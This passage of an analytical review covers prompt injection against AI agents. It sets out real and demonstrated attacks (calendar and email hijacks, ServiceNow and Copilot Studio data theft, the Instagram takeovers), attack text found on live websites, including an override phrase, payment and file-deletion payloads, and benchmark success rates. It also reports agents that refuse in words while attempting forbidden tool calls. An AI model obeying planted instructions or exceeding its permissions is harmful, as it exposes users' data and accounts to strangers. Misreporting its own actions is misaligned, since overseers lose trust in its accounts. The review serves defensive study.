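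The paper demonstrates 14 attack scenarios. In some, the assistant deleted calendar events or sent out the user's emails. In others, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler, or started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. The assistant acted with permissions the user had given it. The attacker needed little more than an email address.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, based on a scoring system rather than a count of successful attempts. They scored likelihood as the average of six factors, including the equipment, expertise and preparation time an attacker would need, and scored impact by the worst of four kinds of harm. An attack that needs only a laptop and an invitation therefore scores high on likelihood even if the model often doesn't act on the planted text.

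Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In June, Google replied that it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injected text. Only the classifiers depend on recognising the attack. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its working products. It still gave the repairs high priority. The researchers estimate that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Google tested its changes internally, so the only public evidence that they work is its own statement.

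### Penetration tests of proprietary systems

In a penetration test, a company lets specialists attack its system to find weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two such tests that a team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary products, which the paper doesn't name. The team wanted to know whether commercial review processes had made these agents safer than open-source ones, and it found weaknesses similar to those in open-source agents.

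One product is an assistant that helps developers fix faults in their code. Anyone who can view a project may file a fault report, much as any customer can open a support ticket. The assistant starts work when the project's owner labels the report. The testers found that text planted in a report could make the assistant call its tools in unintended ways and could distort the fixes it proposed. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report. The testers could also run their own commands on the machine hosting the assistant, and from there reach copies of other customers' projects.

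Ordinary software checked each tool call by comparing the command with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns, but some permitted commands could do more than the developers had realised. The check failed because the tool was too general for a list of patterns to describe safely. A lookup limited to one customer's orders would be much easier to check.

The developers also relied on the owner's approval, telling the testers that anyone who labelled a report consented to everything the agent did with it. But the testers could hide instructions in the report's formatting, so the owner saw a harmless page while the agent received the full text. A clerk who skims ticket 5512 before passing it to the shop's agent could likewise miss planted instructions.

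The other product lets users build their own agents. Eykholt and colleagues tested what a user of that platform could do, so the results are more about weak isolation between the agents and the host than about text from a third party. For the developers' assistant, the team had access to the application code, which sped up the work, but they think a determined outsider could have inferred similar information.

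### Customer-service platforms

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. AppOmni, a security company, describes a test in which a user with very few rights exploited an administrator's agents. The user could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. He wrote instructions in his own ticket's description telling any agent that read it to copy in the text of a ticket he wasn't allowed to see.

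An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the planted ticket. ServiceNow's default settings let agents on the same team find each other and hand over work. The agent brought in a second one that could read and change records, and the confidential text appeared in the attacker's ticket. In other tests, planted text led agents to give the attacker's account the administrator role, which is at least as serious as a password reset. The agents ran with the rights of the person who had started them, not those of the ticket's author. ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection was on throughout.

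ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each sensitive call and that companies put agents with different jobs in separate teams. A company that reviewed only the categorising agent's own tools would have found nothing alarming, because the dangerous tools belonged to another agent. The author had a commercial interest in the result, since on 19 November 2025 AppOmni (2025) announced a product to protect these agents. But ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour, and customers can check the settings he describes.

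Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity built a simplified replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. The replica read incoming emails, looked up the customer and forwarded the request to the right employee. It had access to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records, and an email from a stranger could start it. Zenity's planted email led the agent to fetch customer records and send dozens of them to the attacker's address, without anyone clicking anything. The test doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent was vulnerable to the attack.

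Zenity reported the flaw in February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix in April and paid a reward of $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity tested it and concluded that it consisted mainly of classifiers that blocked the malicious email before it reached the agent. Sharbat argues that other wordings will get through. He is probably right, but the article doesn't include an example.

A later case on the same platform somewhat supports his argument. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a Copilot Studio flaw in which text submitted through a web form could make an agent email customer data to an attacker. Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to Claw Times, a minor outlet that relies on reporting by VentureBeat. The attack again combined a stranger's text, customer records and an email tool,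 but it used a different entry point, so it didn't directly test the 2025 fix.

In July 2025, the company Noma Security reported that an attacker could plant text in a public form for sales enquiries and receive customer data when an agent in Salesforce's Agentforce product later processed the enquiry. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by restricting agents to trusted web addresses and securing an expired domain that an attacker could have used. These changes blocked that route for sending data out, but planted text could still reach the model.

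In April 2026 Security Boulevard reported another attack on Agentforce, which also used a public enquiry form and sent the data out by email. According to Claw Times, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default for actions involving email. This requirement covers more than a list of trusted addresses does, but a person has to judge each message.

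OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, classifies the April findings as an incident because, it says, someone had exploited the flaws in practice. Security Boulevard describes flaws that researchers had found and that "could have allowed" attackers to leak data. If only the researchers exploited them, the monitor has counted a demonstration as an incident.

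## Incidents and attack text found in the wild

The closest real event to the password-reset attack happened on Instagram in the spring of 2026. Attackers asked an AI support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner, to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts. They then reset the passwords, and thousands of people may have lost control of their accounts.

### The Instagram takeovers

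In March, Meta (2026) announced that it was releasing the assistant worldwide on Facebook and Instagram. Its post listed resetting passwords and updating profile settings among the tasks the assistant could carry out itself, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

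Account recovery is difficult to delegate, whether to a person or to software. An online shop can check a request on its website against the customer's login, but a customer who has lost her password can't log in. The shop needs other proof that the account is hers, such as a code it sends to the email address already on file.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes the attack based on a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. The attacker used a connection that appeared to come from near the victim's home town, requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant. He then asked it to link the account to a new email address. A one-time code arrived at that address and let him set a new password.

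404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the attack, prints one of the requests. The request contains a username, an email address, a promise to pass on the code and a thank-you. An honest user who had lost her old email account could have sent the same message, so an input filter looking for suspicious wording would have found little to flag.

Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The method may predate the breach, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

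The total is probably too high. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, the company said it counted people whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had likely entered. Meta called the number an upper bound because some of those people may have reset their own passwords. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security), which broke the news of the Maine filing, instead said that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people.

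Reporters at the *New York Times* saw internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts higher, at roughly 34,000 (Isaac and Tan, 2026, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*). Attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames on more than 3,500. The article doesn't explain what happened to the other 14,000, but attackers may have reset the passwords and then failed to log in.

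The attackers had a motive, because short usernames sell for a lot of money. Those who posted the video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars on resale. Others used stolen accounts, including one belonging to a senior US Space Force official, for propaganda. Meta confirmed that the best-known supposed victim, the dormant Instagram account of the Obama White House, had been hacked, but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

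### Meta's explanation and repair

Meta wrote to Nebraska that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in a separate code path, which should have compared the address the user supplied with the one on the account. The system should have rejected the request when the two didn't match, but it sent a password-reset link to the new address. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told the *New York Times* that some back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

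Meta has an interest in protecting the reputation of its AI products, but its explanation fits the attack, and the company admitted a basic mistake. The result resembles the reset tool in *TACT-Bench*, which accepts any destination address and relies on the agent to check it. In Meta's system, ordinary software was supposed to check the address but didn't. However, the letter describes only a request for a reset link, and Meta didn't explain why the assistant in the videos would link a new address to an account whose owner hadn't logged in.

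Meta wrote that, on the day it discovered the attack, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled all reset links that had come from it. It required users of potentially affected accounts to prove their identity before they could get back in. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

Meta disabled only one of its AI support features, and the others stayed available. Isaac and Tan quote an internal decision to pause one experiment, named "IG Forgot Password Chat", and leave every product on.

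The date of the repair is also uncertain. Stone announced on Monday 1 June that Meta had resolved the issue. But The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked and that more users lost access on Tuesday. Some of those users may have been victims of earlier resets. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates an emergency fix to 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem.

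A strict address check would refuse thieves and also some people who need account recovery because they have lost the email account on file. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original address or to a known device. Someone with access to neither would need a slower route, probably involving a person. Meta told the *New York Times* that its support agents had helped raise the number of users who recovered hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in a year, so it has a reason to keep automated recovery available to as many users as it safely can.

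### What two-factor authentication did

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the user's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it had stopped the attack. The Decoder wrote that the attackers had bypassed it entirely, and CPO Magazine reported the same claim from some victims.

The better evidence is that two-factor authentication worked. Meta wrote that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the account holder had not turned it on. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had targeted protected accounts with password resets but had not taken them over. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers behind the Telegram video also said their method failed against such accounts. People who trade in stolen accounts have little reason to understate what a method can do, so their admission is more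 convincing than Meta's statement alone. The confusion is understandable, since an owner whose password has been reset may well assume that the thief got in.

The second factor helped because the login page still required a code that the attacker didn't have, whatever he had persuaded the assistant to do. But a company can weaken this protection by giving its assistant more tools. Meta's *Customer support* page lists setting up two-factor authentication among its assistant's jobs. If such an assistant could also replace an account's second factor, and nothing else checked who was asking, an attacker could request that too.

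### Whether this was prompt injection

The attackers typed their requests directly into the assistant's chat, so this wasn't indirect injection. Resetting passwords was one of the assistant's jobs, so the tool wasn't unrelated, but it was still privileged because the accounts belonged to other people. The Decoder, following a blog named The CyberSec Guru, calls the assistant a confused deputy, which fits well.

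Many reports called the attack prompt injection. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness*, a reprinted Reuters story, attributes this description to security experts. The Decoder's reason for it is that a language model can't reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one when both are just text. The label is defensible, since the attack was direct and claiming someone else's account as one's own is a kind of manipulation. The model could in principle have asked for proof, as a suspicious clerk might have.

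In his blog post *1st June 2026*, Willison (2026) objected that the attack "hardly even qualifies". He has the better case. The attackers asked for a service that the model offered and lied about who they were, but they didn't get it to abandon its instructions or take on a different task. An ordinary web form with the same missing address check would also have sent the link to the wrong person.

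The label matters because it affects what people try to fix. If the failure was mainly in the model, Meta would need to make the model better at detecting liars. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, doubts that this can succeed. He writes that Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but that there are many others, and "they cannot be blocked as a class". He concludes that such chatbots aren't trustworthy enough for this job.

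His argument is strong against a chatbot that itself decides who owns an account, but weaker against one that only passes requests to software that makes the decision. A working address check would stop every attempt to send a reset link to an unregistered address, however persuasive the attacker was. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift similarly described the fault to Reuters as a model with "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

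Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support workers into handing over accounts. Companies have long had to design recovery procedures on the assumption that staff may be deceived. An assistant that can hold thousands of conversations at once makes a gap in those procedures much easier to exploit.

The Decoder also relays an unconfirmed claim by The CyberSec Guru about a different method, which was still circulating when the article appeared. Attackers reportedly persuaded Meta's assistant to enter a supposed special mode and gave it false evidence that someone had hacked the account. If true, this is a much clearer case of prompt injection, because the attackers tried to change how the model behaved.

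The Instagram attack shows that the password-reset attack on the online shop may not need planted text. If the reset tool accepts any address, an attacker can send a short ticket in the victim's name, claiming to have changed email accounts and asking for the link at the new address. A filter that looks for instructions aimed at the model would find none, because the ticket reads like an ordinary customer request.

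### Attack text on live websites

Indirect prompt injections have also appeared outside laboratories, mostly on web pages. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten examples it found on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes five of them, which range from a nuisance to attempted theft.

| What the text tries to make an agent do | What the agent would need |
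|---|---|
| Refuse to answer questions about the page, on supposed copyright grounds | Only the ability to read the page and answer |
| Credit the page to a named man and recommend him for consulting work | Only the ability to read the page and answer |
| Delete files and directories | Permission to run system commands |
| Reveal a secret API key | Access to a key and a way to send it out |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | A payment tool or saved payment details |

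Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani said that the impact grows with the agent's privileges, so an agent that can only summarise pages carries little risk. The risk to the shop also depends on what its agent can do. The agent has no payment tool, so a ticket containing the PayPal text would achieve nothing, but text asking for a password reset might work.

These examples are evidence that people are attempting such attacks. Sewani argued that the PayPal text was "not a probe" because it gave an exact amount, an exact link and complete steps. He may be right about the intention, but these details don't show that any agent followed the instructions or that anyone lost money. The text asking for an API key mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in security contests, so someone may have written it for an exercise rather than a crime.

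Much of the text was also crude. Forcepoint lists common opening phrases that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions or address any language model reading the page. A filter could easily look for such phrases. Crude examples may be overrepresented among those that researchers find, because researchers can search for the same phrases, and such a search would miss planted text that resembles the rest of the page.

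In July 2026 another security company, Zscaler, reported two websites with text planted for agents. One, described by SC Media, claimed to offer a library of Python code. Its owner had packed the page with hidden search terms so that it would rank highly when a programmer, or an agent helping one, searched for a solution. The visible page asked people to pay for a "developer key". Text hidden off screen gave agents step-by-step instructions and code for paying a "license fee" in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

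The amount was 0.0012 ETH. Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose small sums of about one to five dollars to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people set for their agents. A spending limit reduces the loss from each payment, but a thief can still profit if enough agents pay.

Zscaler then gave an agent tools for web browsing and cryptocurrency payments and tested it in an isolated environment with 26 models. It told the agent to help developers with coding problems and let it choose which tools to use. Four models made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models (3.3 70B and 3.2 90B Vision) and two of Google's Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Flash).

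Four out of 26 is about 15% of the models, but the chance that an agent will pay depends on which models people use and how often each one pays when it reads the page. Both Llama models date from 2024, but Gemini 3 Flash was much newer, so the problem wasn't confined to old models. The page also presented the payment as a normal step in getting the library, which made it a more plausible part of the agent's task than a database query would be during a parcel complaint.

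Zscaler looked for real victims by checking the attacker's Ethereum wallet. The wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the amount on the page. The money could have come from one of the attacker's other sites or from something unrelated. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar websites, some of which asked agents to pay to settle copyright disputes or to download market analyses. That looks like a sustained effort to make money, but Zscaler couldn't confirm from the wallet that any agent paid outside the test.

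Criminals seem to be interested in more than planting text on web pages that an agent might happen to visit. Underhill (2026) reported on 13 August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that they were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents.

### Why a complete attack could go unnoticed

None of these cases is a confirmed criminal attack that follows the full scenario, in which a stranger plants a ticket, the ticket leads an agent to use an unrelated privileged tool, and a victim is harmed. The Instagram thefts caused harm, but the attackers typed their requests themselves and used the assistant for its normal job. The websites contained planted text, but the only confirmed payments happened in Zscaler's test. The OECD's entry on Microsoft's and Salesforce's agents may record only a demonstration.

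An attack of this kind could happen without anyone recognising it. The Instagram thieves posted videos of their method, defaced well-known accounts and locked out owners, who then complained. Even so, by Meta's own dates, the company took 44 days to discover the problem. If a planted ticket led the shop's agent to copy customer records into a reply, the theft would leave fewer signs, because the records would stay in the database, customers could log in as usual and the thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

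A suspicious investigator would need the full text of the ticket, including any part hidden on the clerk's screen, and a record of the model's context and the calls it then made. If the company had kept only the database log, the investigator would find a valid query from the service account, which could just as easily have come from an engineer or a mistake by the model as from an attack. Even in the Instagram case, where the harm was visible, Meta couldn't fully separate the thieves' resets from those of real owners.

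Public records may also give an attack an unhelpful label. On Maine's form, Meta described the type of breach only as "Other", and its letter to Nebraska refers to a vulnerability and a bug. A search of such filings for prompt injection would miss the case, while a count of news stories would probably include it. Neither method would reliably measure how often planted text causes harm.

Companies may have little reason to volunteer the details. According to The Decoder, Meta at first denied that the incident was a data breach, because nobody had broken into its systems. Stone declined to tell TechCrunch how many accounts the attackers had taken. The public learned the official number from a legally required filing, and the higher one from leaked documents. Breach-notification laws generally cover the exposure of personal data, so if planted text led the shop's agent to cancel a few hundred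 orders, the shop might not have to report anything.

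## Experiments on how often agents obey planted instructions

Experimenters plant every message themselves and record every call the agent makes, so their results include failed attacks as well as successful ones, unlike incident records. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Each study has its own definitions of an attempt and a success.

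### How researchers build a test

In most of these experiments, an agent works on a user's task with simulated tools, one tool returns a result containing planted text, and the researchers check whether the agent then makes the tool call the attacker wanted. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. In one case, a user asks about reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews the agent retrieves with a tool contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to book it.

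The researchers combined 17 user tasks with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. They drafted the cases with GPT-4, but about 30% of the attacker instructions lacked a detail the tool needed, such as the currency in an order to sell Bitcoin. The researchers added the missing details by hand. Otherwise the agent would have stopped to ask for them, and the researchers would have counted that as resisting the attack when the instruction was just incomplete.

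About half of the attacker instructions cause harm with a single tool call, as the password reset does. The others resemble the debug query, because the agent must first fetch private data and then email it to the attacker. GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of those cases, and when it did, it sent the data 97.7% of the time. If a support agent built on GPT-4 ran the debug query, the company could not count on it to withhold the reply.

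GPT-4 obeyed the planted instructions in 24% of all cases, the benchmark's headline figure. Adding a stock sentence that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions raised this to 47%. The same sentence lowered Claude 2's rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise. A version of GPT-4 further trained on tool calls obeyed in about 7% of cases, with or without the sentence.

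AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the other well-known benchmark from 2024. It checks the result of each attack with purpose-written code, so no second model has to judge it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise AgentDojo as unrealistic in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* because it simply appends the attacker's instruction to a fixed tool result.

OpenAI retired two of its earlier injection tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because recent models score almost perfectly on them. The 24% for GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would perform. But the near-perfect scores may mean only that developers have learned to handle old attacks.

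### One model, several rates

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, has taken several of these tests.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks, planted in content the agent processes | 3.77%, averaged over attempts |
| Contest attacks, as Anthropic reports them | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| Contest attacks, as OpenAI reports them | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
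| A message board with improper instructions | 52% |

The first figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The attacks in the second and third rows come from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the 20.0%, and OpenAI's card for Astra gives the 27.0%. The two developers may have used different attacks, versions of Sol or safeguards. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than those it first released.

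For the message-board test, OpenAI gave the agent a browsing task with no internet connection but with access to a simulated board. Posts on the board encouraged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% isn't an estimate of what Sol would do in ordinary use. Astra read the board less often and followed none of the improper instructions.

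Even the ranking of models can change between tests. The smaller models Terra and Luna resisted slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's automated test, with rates of 3.32% and 2.94%, but did worse than Sol on Gray Swan's attacks.

Studies also differ in which runs they include. Zhan and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent produced unusable output. Other researchers include runs in which the agent finished its job without opening the planted message, which lowers the measured rate of obedience even though these runs don't test whether the agent would resist. Studies define "direct" attacks differently too. OpenAI uses the term for a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions, while Chen and colleagues include any harmful request from a user.

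### Planted notes in a support queue

*DUMA-Bench* most closely resembles the debug-query attack of the 2026 tests. Six of its tasks plant collaborator notes in a support agent's ticket queue, and one note combines a dump of access tokens with a routine request. After each run, ordinary software replays the agent's calls and checks the state of the simulated system.

The researchers tested 14 models and ran each task five times. When the agent worked alone, attacks in these support tasks succeeded 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 24.9% when a second model, GPT-4o-mini, played a support worker who talked to the agent during the task. The simulated worker, which wasn't necessarily hostile, made the conversation longer and gave the agent more chances to act, and the experiment can't separate these effects. A shop whose agent starts on each ticket automatically is more like the setup where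 the agent worked alone, while a shop whose clerks chat with the agent is more like the one with a simulated worker.

The rates differed widely between models. Over all eight groups of tasks, with a simulated user present, the rate was 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.3% for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5's rate rose from 25.7% without a user to 64.7% with one. In another set of runs, apparently on a smaller group of models without the GPT-5 family, the rate for the support tasks with a user present was only about 9%. So a few models probably account for much of the 24.9%.

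*DUMA-Bench*'s scoring may also inflate its rates. It counts an attack as successful if the agent fails any of the task's checks, and some checks can require an action as well as forbid one. An agent that ignored a hostile note but mishandled the ticket could therefore be counted as a successful attack. The notes also appear to come from colleagues, whose requests an agent has more reason to follow than a customer's. For both reasons, the rates for planted tickets could be lower than these.

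Three other tasks are closer to account theft. The agent can change a customer's email address or issue a refund, and the pressure comes from someone asking for a service the agent provides, as in the Instagram takeovers. In one task, a caller claims a manager has authorised a change of address. Another is a control in which a genuine customer should get her refund. The rate for the three tasks was 4.0% without a simulated user and 16.9% with one.

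### Where the planted text sits

An agent can only follow planted text that it reads. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* measured the effect of position by moving the planted text from the first tool result to each of the next four. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, and had 20 office tasks, including checking permissions and tidying files.

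| Tool result with the planted text | Followed | Not followed after the agent reached that result | Never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The rate at which the agent followed the planted text drops from 60% to zero as the text is placed later in the task, mostly because the agent finished before reaching it. None of the tasks needed more than three tool calls, so the agent was unlikely to reach the fourth and fifth positions. Among the runs that did reach the text, the agent followed it in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These are too few runs to tell whether the model itself becomes more resistant later in a task. The 60% figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%.

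In the late-parcel example, the agent fetches the ticket first and has been told to deal with it, so the ticket's position doesn't protect the shop. A note planted in an old order record might be less useful to the attacker, since the agent may answer the customer without opening that record.

The same experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no successful attacks at any position. When the planted text was in the first tool result, Haiku answered 9 of the 20 tasks without calling a tool, so it never saw the attack. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and didn't carry out the attacker's instruction. Only those 11 are evidence of resistance, since a support agent that never opened tickets would also score zero but would be useless to the shop.

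The study then compared wordings of the attack on GPT-4o-mini, always placing it in the first tool result. A plain request succeeded in 5 of 20 runs. Text that claimed authority succeeded in 12, text that presented the extra action as helpful in 11, and text that assigned the model a new role in 15. With so few runs, chance could explain these differences, although the gap between a plain request and a claim of authority narrowly missed statistical significance. Because the attacker chooses the wording, the highest of these rates matters more to a company than their average.

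### Attacks that improve after failure

Chen and colleagues had software rewrite the attacks. Their platform simulates more than 50 systems in 14 fields, including customer service, with working copies of the interfaces that agents use for Gmail, Salesforce and PayPal. An automated attacker chose from over 200 strategies, tried them on a stand-in agent, checked the effects on the simulated accounts and revised its attempts. People then reviewed the attacks, and the researchers ran them against other agents. The full benchmark has 3,876 attack tasks.

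This imitates a persistent attacker better than a fixed list of phrases does, and the success rates are correspondingly high. Attacks by third parties succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit and just over 25% of the time against Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, the most robust agent in the study. But the researchers had already tuned their attacks on another agent, so these figures don't measure the chance that the first planted ticket a shop receives will work.

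The rates also combine attacks that plant text in different places. Some put it in the environment, which includes emails, messages and other content the agent reads while working. Others put it in the descriptions of tools or "skills", which are packaged instructions an agent loads for particular jobs. Attacks through tools and skills consistently succeeded more often than attacks through the environment. A customer can't normally edit the shop's tool descriptions, so the combined figures probably overstate the risk from tickets.

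Agents were more vulnerable when working with communication services such as Gmail and calendars than with payment and shopping services, where they often ignored even obvious attacks. A support agent combines both kinds of work, since it reads strangers' messages and can change customers' accounts.

In one of the paper's examples, the attacker plants a fake email thread in which the user seems to have approved releasing some data. The agent reads the thread, takes it as consent, retrieves confidential records from Salesforce and sends them to the attacker. A message to the shop could likewise include a forged exchange in which a manager agrees to send a customer her "full account history". The agent might then send the records even though nothing in the message told it to abandon its task.

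### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Chen and colleagues noticed that agents on two of the frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. They suspect this happens because the agents issue several tool calls in one batch without considering each call's consequences. Anyone who judged such an agent only by its replies would conclude that it had resisted the attack.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured this mismatch in six models. In its tests, the user asked for forbidden data or actions in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and typed the manipulation directly into the conversation instead of planting it in data. The researchers gave the models simulated tools and recorded both the final reply and every attempted tool call.

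Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they refused in words but attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs under that prompt. All six models did this at least once. The mismatch was worst for GPT-5.2 under a prompt that encouraged tool use. It refused in 266 runs and had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The corresponding share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

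The researchers scored only the last reply, so a response counted as a refusal may have come after the tool call. For example, a model may fetch patient records and then refuse to show them because of what they contain. If the shop's agent refused after running the debug query, the customers' rows would stay in its context window and the attacker would get nothing. But refusing after a password reset would not undo the reset.

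In one recorded run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the request was a manipulation and that it should follow security rules, but it still tried to read four production secrets with a tool. It reasoned that the tool's own access controls would determine whether this was allowed, and those controls blocked the calls. The shop's debug query runs under a service account that is allowed to read everything, so the same reasoning there would lead to a leak.

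The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with a neutral prompt, 73% with the prompt about authorisation and 16% with the one that encouraged tool use. A company that tells its support agent to be proactive may unknowingly make forbidden calls more likely.

Some models seem careful only because they use their tools less. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Sonnet made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share without a forbidden call was between 11% and 24% for all six models. A support agent has to call tools on every ticket, so this second comparison is more relevant to the shop.

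### Training models to disregard planted text

Developers now train models specifically to resist injection. They want the model to follow instructions from the developer and the user, treat instructions in a tool result as information about the text, and still answer the customer's question about her parcel.

OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. GPT-Red is rewarded for finding successful attacks. OpenAI then uses these attacks to train a model to handle attacks better, a method called adversarial training. In a support setting, the attacker would plant text in a ticket, and the training would favour runs in which the agent answered the customer and ignored the planted text.

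On OpenAI's automated test of indirect attacks, the share that failed rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so about one eighteenth as many succeeded. Astra scored 99.99% on direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions. GPT-Red helped to train Astra and also supplied the test, so Astra may do less well against attackers who use different methods.

### The newest models on other people's attacks

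Gray Swan's attacks are a more independent check on the developers' claims. Its benchmark for Astra contains 1,810 attacks from its contests in the first months of 2026, covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The attackers' goals include data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments. OpenAI reports that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

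Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, for resistance to injection. According to the comparison that Schneier on Security quotes, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Astra had not yet come out, and attacks on the best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

Part of the gap between Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% could come from differences in set-up, so these rates aren't enough to conclude that Opus 5 is four times safer. Sol's two published rates, 20.0% and 27.0%, suggest that a change of set-up can move the same model's rate by seven points. Both Opus 5 and Astra seem to resist these attacks far better than models from a year earlier.

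All of these attacks are also older than the models they were tested on. Contestants wrote the benchmark's attacks months before Astra was released, so they couldn't tailor them to its weaknesses. An adaptive attack, in which the attacker studies a particular model or defence and revises the text to suit it, could succeed more often.

The success rate also depends on the type of work the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking, which gives it more room to reason before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company that chose the model for its coding score could therefore have underestimated the risk of using it in a browser.

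The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a good result, but a smaller improvement than the headline suggests. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent using the earlier Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and extended thinking off, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 129 environments either. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

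### What repetition does to a low rate

The earlier calculation for repeated tickets, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* attempts that each succeed with chance *p*, assumed that the attempts are independent. Several published results give rates for both one attempt and many, so the formula can be compared with the observed rates. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

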